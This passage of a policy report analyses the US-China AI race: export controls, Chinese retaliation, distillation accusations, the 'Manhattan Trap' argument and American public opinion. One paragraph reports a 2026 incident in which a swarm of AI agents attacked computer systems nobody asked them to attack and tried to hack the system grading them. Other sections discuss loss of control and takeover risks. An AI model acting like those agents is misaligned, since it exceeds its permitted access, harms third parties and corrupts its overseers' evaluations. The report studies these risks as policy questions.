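There is evidence that security officials are worried about AI, but little evidence that they want to go slower. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the defence department. Officials who see a 10% risk may still want to go faster if they think a Chinese lead would be worse. In his January memorandum, Hegseth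 openly ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and the National Security Agency fought to keep using Mythos.

### A race between companies is not a logroll

Competition could make developers move faster than any of them wants, even if nobody trades favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each get 3 if both take their time over safety and 1 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it wins the customers and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

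The partners in a logroll want different things and consent to one another's programmes. In the AI race, the developers all want the lead, and each would gladly stop the others. The remedies also differ, because ending a race requires the competitors to reach an agreement, while outsiders who want to end a logroll have to break up an existing one.

OpenAI and Anthropic behaved like competitors looking for a way out of the race. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. Logrolling partners would have little reason to ask for limits on the programmes they had traded for. Amodei attributes the danger partly to "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Karpf distrusts him but agrees about the incentives. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, who used to help run the US Treasury's reviews of foreign investment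 and doesn't sell AI models, expects those incentives to make a slowdown unlikely.

The government still affects the race because developers may need its help to stop racing. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back products, and Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination will need government support. OpenAI's silence about enforcement matters because a developer that promised to wait would still gain by cheating if, as in the prisoner's dilemma, hurrying alone is worth 4.

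Trump refused to slow down, citing competition with China, although Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for restraint. The race narrative is blocking that restraint, so it can prolong a commercial race that it did not start. That would be a smaller role than Snyder gives to strategic myths, and it doesn't require the companies and the security agencies to trade support.

### How other countries reacted

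Snyder's partners hurt themselves mainly through the resistance they provoke abroad. American AI policy has provoked some, most visibly over chips and minerals.

In May 2024 China opened a third state investment fund for chips with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two funds combined. The first fund dates from 2014, so China's ambition predates the American controls of October 2022. But the controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Relaxing a control may not undo the reaction to it. When Washington later allowed H200 sales, Beijing let in few of the chips.

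China quickly retaliated against American export controls by restricting its mineral exports. On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, radar and optical equipment. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Within two weeks China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. After Trump met Xi that autumn, each government suspended its latest measure for a year.

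The second exchange is good evidence that the policy was self-defeating, because the United States provoked a threat to its own factories and then suspended the new restriction. But the two countries were also fighting over tariffs, so the exchange was not only about AI.

Export controls have reduced Nvidia's sales in China. When the government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, though he had an interest in making the controls look costly. But Nvidia's total revenue had already more than doubled, to about $130 billion, in the year to January 2025, when the controls had been in force for more than two years. The bargain doesn't seem to have ruined Nvidia, because the rush for AI that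 led to its losses in China also made it far richer elsewhere.

The AI Diffusion Rule caused resentment among allies by limiting chip sales even to some NATO members, such as Poland. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, to make Europe "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence", including up to five very large computing centres. These centres offer only partial independence if they run on Nvidia chips, and Europe has economic reasons to build them anyway. America's allies are hedging, which is a much milder reaction than the alliance Germany's rivals formed against it before 1914.

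### How weaker rules could make everyone less safe

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* concerns a different way for the policy to defeat itself. Its author, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than any safety rule could. He asks whether deregulation would make competing countries safer, and does not dispute that they are competing.

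In his analysis, the belief depends on three assumptions.

1. A faster country gains a lead that lasts. Abiri replies that software spreads quickly and that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

2. Rules slow innovation a great deal. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and he draws on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness.

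3. Extra speed adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. He replies that deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, helps small groups build biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually leads countries to deploy AI they can't control.

If all three assumptions are false, a country that drops its rules becomes less safe and gives its rival a reason to drop its own. Both countries end up less safe, and neither gets further ahead.

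Later developments have weakened his reply to the first assumption the most. Its figures date from 2025 and compare public models, but Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now have models far more powerful than those they have released, a lead that such a comparison can't measure. His second reply relies heavily on an analogy with industries such as carmaking. At least some useful rules do slow developers down, since that is the purpose of the speed limits Amodei proposes.

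Events have strengthened the third reply. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Such an attack would harm everyone, including the companies and agencies that favoured speed. But the takeover is Amodei's forecast, and the 2026 incident doesn't show that weaker government rules caused the failure.

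Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, namely companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. This explanation resembles Snyder's account of why myths last, but Abiri does not describe the companies and politicians trading support for separate programmes.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They call this an internal critique, meaning that they grant the racers' assumptions and show what follows from them.

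They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require the technology to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that protects a nuclear power from attack. They also grant that states act rationally to survive and understand what superintelligence could do.

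They derive three dangers from these assumptions. The first is war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike and hope to avoid a nuclear reply. The United States could escape this danger if China did not understand the stakes, but one of the assumptions is that it does. The project would probably be too large to keep secret. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and America could lose it.

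The second danger is that the winner loses control of the system it builds. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that built it. The sudden leap in capability that would make the system decisive would also make it hardest to control, and haste would leave less time for safety work. The third danger exists even if the winner keeps control, because whoever commanded such a system could dominate citizens at home as easily as enemies abroad. That would probably end American democracy.

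Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below show the difference.

| What one side gets | Both wait | Both hurry | It hurries alone | It waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a trust dilemma, hurrying alone brings a payoff of 2, less than the 3 from waiting together, because even the winner faces war, loss of control or tyranny. Each side will therefore hurry only if it fears that the other will. The remedy is verification, which Katzke and Futerman think would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the economy.

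That last assumption now looks weak. The most powerful American models belong to companies that also sell AI to the public, and those models come from the same research as the commercial products. An inspector would have to tell a dangerous training run from a commercial one, and the dispute over perplexity shows that even two American companies find it hard to agree on a measure.

The United States and China also have little trust in each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). TechRadar reported a complaint from the Chinese side that the American companies' slowdown proposal was a "Cold War tactic".

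Katzke and Futerman's argument is also narrower than their paper's title may suggest. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology, which they described in 2024 as the dominant American view. Military contracts, factory subsidies and AI exports could all continue without the race they warn against. Their argument for restraint and the argument for racing both depend on superintelligence being militarily decisive.

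These dangers fit Snyder's most distinctive claim better than the trade losses do. Nvidia can lose the Chinese market and still prosper, and mineral shortages mainly hurt manufacturers. A war between nuclear powers or an uncontrollable AI would leave no member of a coalition better off. But neither has happened, so this part of the argument that the race policy is self-defeating depends on forecasts.

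### The case that the policy has worked

Defenders of the controls can reply that the backlash was worth it because the controls slowed China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own bureau's work, but Liang had no such motive. US officials also suspected that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which suggests they still thought Chinese buyers wanted American hardware badly enough to smuggle it.

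China's investment in its own chips doesn't prove that the controls failed, either. A country can spend heavily on a substitute and still have less computing power for years than if it had bought from Nvidia. The controls would backfire if the substitute eventually left China stronger than open trade would have, and nobody can observe that yet.

American investment has produced remarkable systems. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is strong evidence of the system's ability, but showing a lead over China would require knowing what Chinese developers have kept private. The proof is also little evidence of the coalition's part in the achievement. Private investors supplied most of the money and expected to earn it back from customers, so much of the spending would probably have happened without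 the race narrative.

Whether the policy has gone too far depends partly on the size of the American lead. Amodei believes that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead, and that even a year or two would greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, some of the current speed adds risk without adding security, which is what Snyder means by overexpansion. But if Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a slowdown of a year or two would erase the lead unless China slowed down too.

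## Could China's conduct explain the policy without a coalition?

If a rival is close behind and AI has obvious military uses, a government might compete hard even if no groups at home were trading favours. Realists think the United States is in that position, and that some firms and agencies benefit from its AI policy simply because they sell or run what the country needs.

### The realist case

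The argument is most persuasive without superintelligence. AI already helps armed forces choose targets and helps intelligence agencies find flaws in software, which is why the National Security Agency fought to keep Anthropic's Mythos. The Chinese military is working on similar uses. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, the army's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and help with targeting after losing communications. In another, the Academy of Military Sciences tested target recognition in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The army may never field these systems, but an American defence planner could hardly ignore them.

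China is also close behind. Most of the experts VandeHei (2026) consulted for *Inside China's mind on AI* put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. Graylin puts the gap at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Zhou Li (2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on AI and global governance, that a model the Beijing company Moonshot released in July came fourth among 189 in one independent ranking. These comparisons leave out unreleased models on both sides, and a cautious American official would plan for the smaller gap.

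Some of China's advantages could matter more as AI spreads through the economy. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. China also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Its main weakness is chips, where Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. A realist would therefore expect Washington to restrict chip sales to China, even at the expense of American chipmakers.

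Realists also argue that a government can't know what a rival will want in ten years, so it has to prepare for what the rival could do. They disagree about how much preparation that takes, so a real threat can justify competing but doesn't determine how far a government should go. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the two countries compete over technology because they want different world orders, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape that order. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* notes a new interest in Washington in offensive realism, which expects states to take every good chance to gain power. It nevertheless recommends restraint, with more attention to economic interests and less to deterring war everywhere.

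Realism explains why the policy has lasted. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, finds that the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI, although they differed in emphasis. These administrations had different donors and different allies in the technology industry, so a common threat is a simpler explanation than a coalition that lasted through two changes of government.

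If nobody profited from the rivalry, a prudent government would probably still restrict some chips, buy AI for its armed forces and spy on Chinese developers. It is harder to see why such a government would block state AI laws or let companies train models on more copyrighted work. Companies would want both even if China had no AI industry. The threat from China can explain why the United States competes with it in AI, but not every policy that lobbyists have tied to that competition.

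### The dispute over copying models

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

In distillation, a developer asks another, usually stronger, model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and turned the results into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

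According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, American agencies alleged that Chinese companies spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms and used proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

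China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of wanting a monopoly on computing power, threatened countermeasures and offered talks. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry's main defence, that distillation is common, doesn't answer the charge that the companies evaded restrictions. Moonshot had answered more directly in July, saying its Kimi K3 model came from its own innovations.

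Chinese papers confirm part of the American charge, because they openly describe training on the outputs of American models. Some of the researchers worked for the military. One intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. But a published experiment with a few thousand answers is very different from a secret campaign with millions of requests.

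OpenAI and Anthropic had an interest in the accusation, because action against cheap Chinese competitors would help them. Both had complained earlier in 2026 about distillation by firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and all three firms later appeared on the agencies' list. But the agencies had their own reason to worry about Chinese capabilities, and nothing suggests that either side gave anything up for the other, so this looks like a shared interest.

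The agencies wrote that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the copying of American AI models but don't direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes the government only as probably aware of it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

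People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, chip controls alone can't preserve the American lead, and a realist would want to guard access to the models as well. But distillation also makes racing ahead less valuable, because Chinese developers can use each American advance to train their next model. Still, it is a poor way to overtake a rival, since the Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily would be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

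### What China is trying to build

China's main AI plans focus on using the technology widely. VandeHei describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, a target from the AI+ Initiative that the government published in August 2025. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. A national programme called "East Data, West Computing" puts data centres in regions with plentiful energy. Total public spending is hard to establish because provinces, state banks and state-owned telephone companies all contribute. But VandeHei reports that China is within half a year of the United States after investing a fraction as much, which suggests that it is not running an all-out race.

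Domestic problems give Beijing reasons to want AI in factories and offices. China's population has shrunk for four consecutive years, youth unemployment is 19%, and consumers buy too little of what the country makes. In a conference speech in July 2026, Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to the state broadcaster's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026). He also wants influence abroad. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and 29 countries had just become founding members of a new AI organisation in Shanghai. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took Xi's attendance at the conference as a sign that AI had become a pillar of geopolitical strategy.

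By this report's definition, China has an expansionist AI policy too. It is increasing its power in AI, spreading its technology abroad and developing military uses. But that doesn't necessarily mean China is racing to build superintelligence first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that it is. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, criticises the zero-sum story in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Rendall and colleagues agree with both. They don't yet see as much secrecy or as many technology controls as in the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Zhou's essay contains perhaps the best evidence for this view, although Zhou uses it to praise Chinese openness. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) have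 all published the full weights of leading models, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run them. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to let its best companies give so much away. But a company that is behind can win customers by giving models away, and it can stop once it is ahead.

Chinese executives talk about superintelligence, and Alibaba made it a goal in 2025. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told NBC News that "in reality, they're selling cloud services" (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). American executives deserve the same suspicion, since OpenAI and Anthropic also have products to sell.

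Some recent evidence supports the view that there is a race. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* discusses a Chinese term that can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". In the government's 2017 plan, readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. The new Five-Year Plan lists it separately from general-purpose language models, so AGI is now the likelier meaning. More Chinese scientists also see self-improving AI as a promising route to AGI. But according to ChinaTalk, they generally don't imagine a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the scenario in which a lead of a few months would be decisive.

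Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, goes further and describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest isn't a race and wouldn't be worth running. They and Ferguson disagree partly about what "race" means. Ferguson's description requires only that two powers compete without an agreement, which the superpowers plainly do, whereas a race for decisive victory requires a finish line that both are trying to reach.

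In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and it may have been expressing only its own view. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

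A few days after the *Qiushi* article, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both leaders gave up little by making these statements. Still, a government that publicly says it fears losing control of AI has a reason to accept limits that a government set on winning the AI race would refuse.

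The party also fears for its own control. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's effort in AI is inseparable from the need to preserve party rule. China's intelligence chief warned in September that AI could threaten political and ideological security. This fear makes an uncontrollable superintelligence unattractive to Beijing. It also makes dependence on American models dangerous, which gives Beijing a reason to build its own even if it expects no decisive victory.

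The evidence therefore fits a China that is competing hard in AI better than one that is secretly racing to superintelligence, though less clearly than it did two years ago. Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right that Americans constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, even if China is now starting to move towards one. Rendall and colleagues warn that the race narrative could push China into racing.

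### Competition without a finish line

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon early in the Biden administration, offers a way to take China seriously without the race narrative. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl (2026) rejects the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor". He divides the contest into several parts, including the best models, computing power, influence over the technology other countries use, and AI in machines such as robots and weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others.

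Kahl thinks the United States is ahead in models, though by less than before. The best Chinese models are already almost as good at drafting text or writing routine code. The larger American advantage is in computing power. American companies control about 70% of the world's supply for AI, and Chinese companies control about 10%. China may do better at selling cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas and neither wins overall.

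Kahl still wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared dangers, and he worries that selling China the H200 could help its companies gain ground in those other areas. So someone can reject the central claim of the race narrative and still support much of the policy that its promoters want. The narrative matters more for the pace, because a government that believes the finish line is a year away will see every safety rule as a harmful delay, whereas it would have time for such rules in a long contest.

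Kahl's argument is weakest where a lead in one area could produce leads in others. If AI systems learn to design better chips, robots and successors to themselves, a lead in models might spread to everything else. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who believe in a decisive advantage expect this to happen, and expect AI to remove shortages of chips and energy. AI does more of the work of building AI now than when Kahl wrote. But progress is still limited by how fast factories and power stations can be built, and China is good at building both.

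### Does China have a coalition of its own?

Several Chinese groups gain from self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic alternatives. The army wants chips that no foreign government can cut off. Industrial ministries gain budgets and authority. State chip funds have billions to invest, and provinces want data centres and factories. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC gain customers who might otherwise buy abroad.

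American policy helped to create some of these interests. After Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the company badly needed domestic suppliers. Later export controls led buyers who would have preferred Nvidia to turn to Huawei. Snyder usually starts with domestic groups whose programmes provoke foreigners, but here foreign pressure strengthened the groups. However, China's policy of self-reliance began before the blacklisting.

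Much of the burden of China's support for domestic chips falls on its AI developers. A company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek would train better models sooner on Nvidia's chips, yet in 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. After companies complained that domestic chips used more power, some provinces reportedly cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres that used them. This is the closest Chinese parallel to a logrolling trade, because the companies gave up Nvidia's chips, which helped Huawei, and got cheaper electricity. But they had no real choice about the chips, so the discount looks like compensation from the state rather than a favour from Huawei's other supporters.

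Military-civil fusion could provide another channel for trades. Under this policy, the armed forces draw on technology from civilian companies and universities, which can get military contracts and research money in return. American officials cite it as a reason to treat any Chinese technology company as a possible supplier to the army. But a contract is a purchase, as it was when the Pentagon hired OpenAI. A logroll would require more, such as generals defending Huawei's subsidies in return for Huawei's support for a larger navy. Any such bargaining would happen in private, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt it in China than in the United States.

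The chip funds look more like the programmes Snyder describes that persist despite failure. In 2022 corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the first fund, and two years later the government opened a third, larger one. Beneficiaries could have protected the programme from the consequences of its failures. But Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips in the meantime, which gave even an honest planner a reason to spend more.

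### Kelly's China and Xi's

In 2012, the year Xi became party leader, Robert Kelly classed China as a late developer whose leaders struggled to control its interest groups. If that were still true, we would expect the army, the ministries and the big state-backed firms to each get their own AI programme, because the central leadership could not refuse them.

Xi has often refused to accommodate powerful groups. His government punished technology companies from late 2020, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. Generals whom Xi can dismiss at will are poorly placed to demand favours. Xi also told officials in July 2025 that not every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The leader of a cartelized system would struggle to say this, because each province's share would be part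 of the bargain.

Snyder would therefore probably class today's China as unitary, with a single ruler in place of a committee. But the centre doesn't decide everything. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that intellectuals help shape Chinese policy and that bureaucrats don't fully control the companies. The provinces had also rushed into AI before Xi complained.

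That rush resembles what Susan Shirk found in other areas, where officials try to please Xi by taking his wishes too far. Partners in a logroll obtain programmes that the leader would rather not pay for, while eager officials exaggerate programmes that he already likes. Xi had promoted AI for years before the provinces built too much of it, so Shirk's pattern fits better than logrolling. An introduction to Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* says Xi has a "messianic belief" that AI can fix all the country's problems. If he overestimates AI, few officials will risk telling him.

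Kelly's classification may have fit the China of 2012, but it fits Chinese AI policy poorly now. This matters for the United States too, because two countries with very different political systems have both adopted expansionist AI policies. A realist would take that as evidence that the rivalry itself is responsible. But the two policies differ in content, and the political systems may help explain why American officials talk about winning while Chinese officials talk about adoption.

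### How each side's hawks help the other's

Advocates of a harder line in Washington and Beijing can strengthen each other without cooperating. American officials who want tighter controls can cite China's chip funds as proof of its ambition, while Chinese officials who want another chip fund can cite the controls as proof that the United States intends to hold China back. When either side gets the policy it wants, the other gains a new argument. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* compares the sequence of American controls and Chinese responses to a snowball.

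Chinese reactions to American conduct are easy to find in print. Zhou's survey of world AI cites the $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme and foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. It also presents the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a sign of deep contradictions over who controls AI. The article that quotes Cai, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, traces American pressure from Huawei's blacklisting to reports that the second Trump administration considered banning Chinese models. According to analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), Xi's warning draws on an old domestic story about what China lost by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

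In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. Anyone in Beijing who wanted a Chinese AGI programme could quote the recommendation without exaggerating, much as American companies have quoted Chinese plans.

All three explanations can account for the escalation. Realists see a security dilemma, in which each state's precautions make the other less safe even if both judge correctly. Under misperception, each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Under logrolling, domestic groups welcome the other side's reaction because it helps them defend their budgets. The explanations make different predictions for when tension falls. Hawks who are honestly mistaken should be open to reassurance, whereas a coalition should look for a new reason to keep spending. The meeting in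 Shenzhen won't be a clean test, because Washington announced new chip limits only days before it, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the limits to strain the truce.

### The three explanations compared

American chip policy is the best place to compare the explanations, because the government has changed it often and the changes have clear winners and losers. The original controls fit realism, since they cost powerful American companies money in order to weaken a rival. The sales of the H20 and H200 fit less well, because Washington eased those limits in 2025, when Chinese models were catching up and a realist would expect it to hold firm. Supporters of the sales replied that American chips would keep China dependent. That is a strategic argument, but Nvidia also had a lot to gain from the sales. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign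 that Washington hasn't consistently been racing.

Unlike the other two explanations, misperception can account for why some officials with no commercial stake believed that China was racing to AGI and made policy that hurt American industry. They may have projected their own expectations about AI onto Beijing. If China now adopts the goal of AGI partly in response to their policy, their mistake will have helped create the race they believed in, and later evidence will no longer show that they were mistaken.

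Logrolling has the least direct evidence of the three explanations. It would explain why the policy package is so broad, but so would lobbying by separate groups that use a real rivalry to get what they already wanted. The table applies each explanation to American policy. Its predictions are inferences from the theories, because none of these writers has tested the three against one another on AI.

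| | Realism predicts | Misperception predicts | Logrolling predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Limits tighten as China catches up and ease as the danger falls | Policy jumps after alarming events | Programmes grow when partners strike bargains, and outlast the original threat | Washington restricted chips in 2022, eased some limits in 2025 while China was catching up, and tightened them in November 2026. Nobody has found a bargain behind these changes |
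| Targets | Whatever gives China military power, even if American firms lose sales | Whatever officials fear, even if China's effort lies elsewhere | Each partner's programme, with exceptions that protect the partners | Chip limits hit a real Chinese weakness and cost Nvidia sales. Some officials aimed them at a race to AGI that China was not clearly running. American-owned data centres got exceptions |
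| Response to new information | Policy follows changes in China's strength and aims | Beliefs change slowly, but strong evidence corrects them | Programmes survive while the arguments for them change | The goal moved from reaching AGI first to exporting American technology, and part of the policy changed with it. Chinese interest in adoption has not ended talk of a race |
| Distribution of benefits | Gains and losses fall wherever security requires | No steady pattern, since errors can hurt anyone | Partners gain, and outsiders pay most of the cost | Developers, builders and military suppliers gained. Nvidia lost sales in China and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, with no sign of compensation from other groups |

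## Can open politics hold such a coalition back?

Voters may be able to limit the AI race whether or not a coalition is driving it. Snyder expects democracies to pull back from overexpansion sooner than other states, because the people who pay for it can vote and critics can publicly dispute the case for it. The November 2026 congressional elections were the first in which AI companies and their critics both spent heavily.

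### How voters are supposed to correct a policy

Open politics can hold such a coalition back only if people notice a harm or expense and connect it with the policy. An opposition party can then win votes by publicising it, while journalists and independent experts test the claims used to justify the policy. A leader who expects to lose office over the policy has a reason to scale it back, even if the groups behind it object.

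This takes time, and voters usually react to harm that has already happened, as Farrell pointed out about Iraq. A country can tolerate that delay when its government has built too many ships. But a late reaction would be useless against the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, such as a war between nuclear powers or an AI that nobody can control, so voters would have to act on a forecast to prevent them.

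Elections can also strengthen a myth, as in 1960, when voters could not check Kennedy's claims of a missile gap because the evidence was secret. Undemocratic states can learn too. Snyder writes that Soviet leaders retreated when events disproved their belief that the United States was both aggressive and passive.

### What Americans want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that in September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% thought it was too quick. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% similarly wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran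 that survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to make America more competitive in AI, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in the result.

The argument about China does change some minds. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When Politico's pollsters asked about slowing down and perhaps falling behind, opinion split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But in an April 2026 survey, a majority still chose stricter rules when told that China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

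Voters support parts of expansionist AI policy. Swartz also reports that in March 2025 a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Export controls are compatible with both, since they can slow China without loosening rules at home. Public opinion conflicts most with the companies' demand for fewer rules.

Many people also have a mistaken picture of the contest. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Most experts put the best American models ahead by some months. The belief that America is behind resembles the belief in a missile gap, and advocates of a race could exploit it. But only 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too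 fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the September poll, about 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control that important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

### The 2026 elections

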